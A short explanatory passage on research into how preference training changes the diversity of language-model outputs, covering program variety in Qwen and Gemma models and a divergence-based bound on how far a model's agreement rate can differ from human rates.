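Before training, the Qwen models wrote more varied programs than humans did, and training reduced that variety. Training made the Gemma models' programs more varied, but slightly more of them were invalid, which is the closest result in this study to a loss of fluency. The study did not report whether the valid programs solved the problems.

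Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the model's and the target's rates of agreement differ by at most √KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q is the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. For a single-token answer with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the rates can differ by at most 0.1. For a 100-token story with the same divergence per token, the total is 1 nat and the limit is 1, which is no constraint because two rates can never differ by more than 1. The result is therefore useful for survey answers but guarantees little about stories or long replies.

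More examples also can't remove narrowing that is built into the preference objective. Skobelev and colleagues split a tuned model's excess agreement into two parts: the distance between the trained model and the optimum of its objective, and the distance between that optimum and human answers. Under suitable conditions, more data shrinks the first part, but the second can remain. They did not test whether a chat model retrained on varied human writing keeps the quality it gained from preference fine-tuning.
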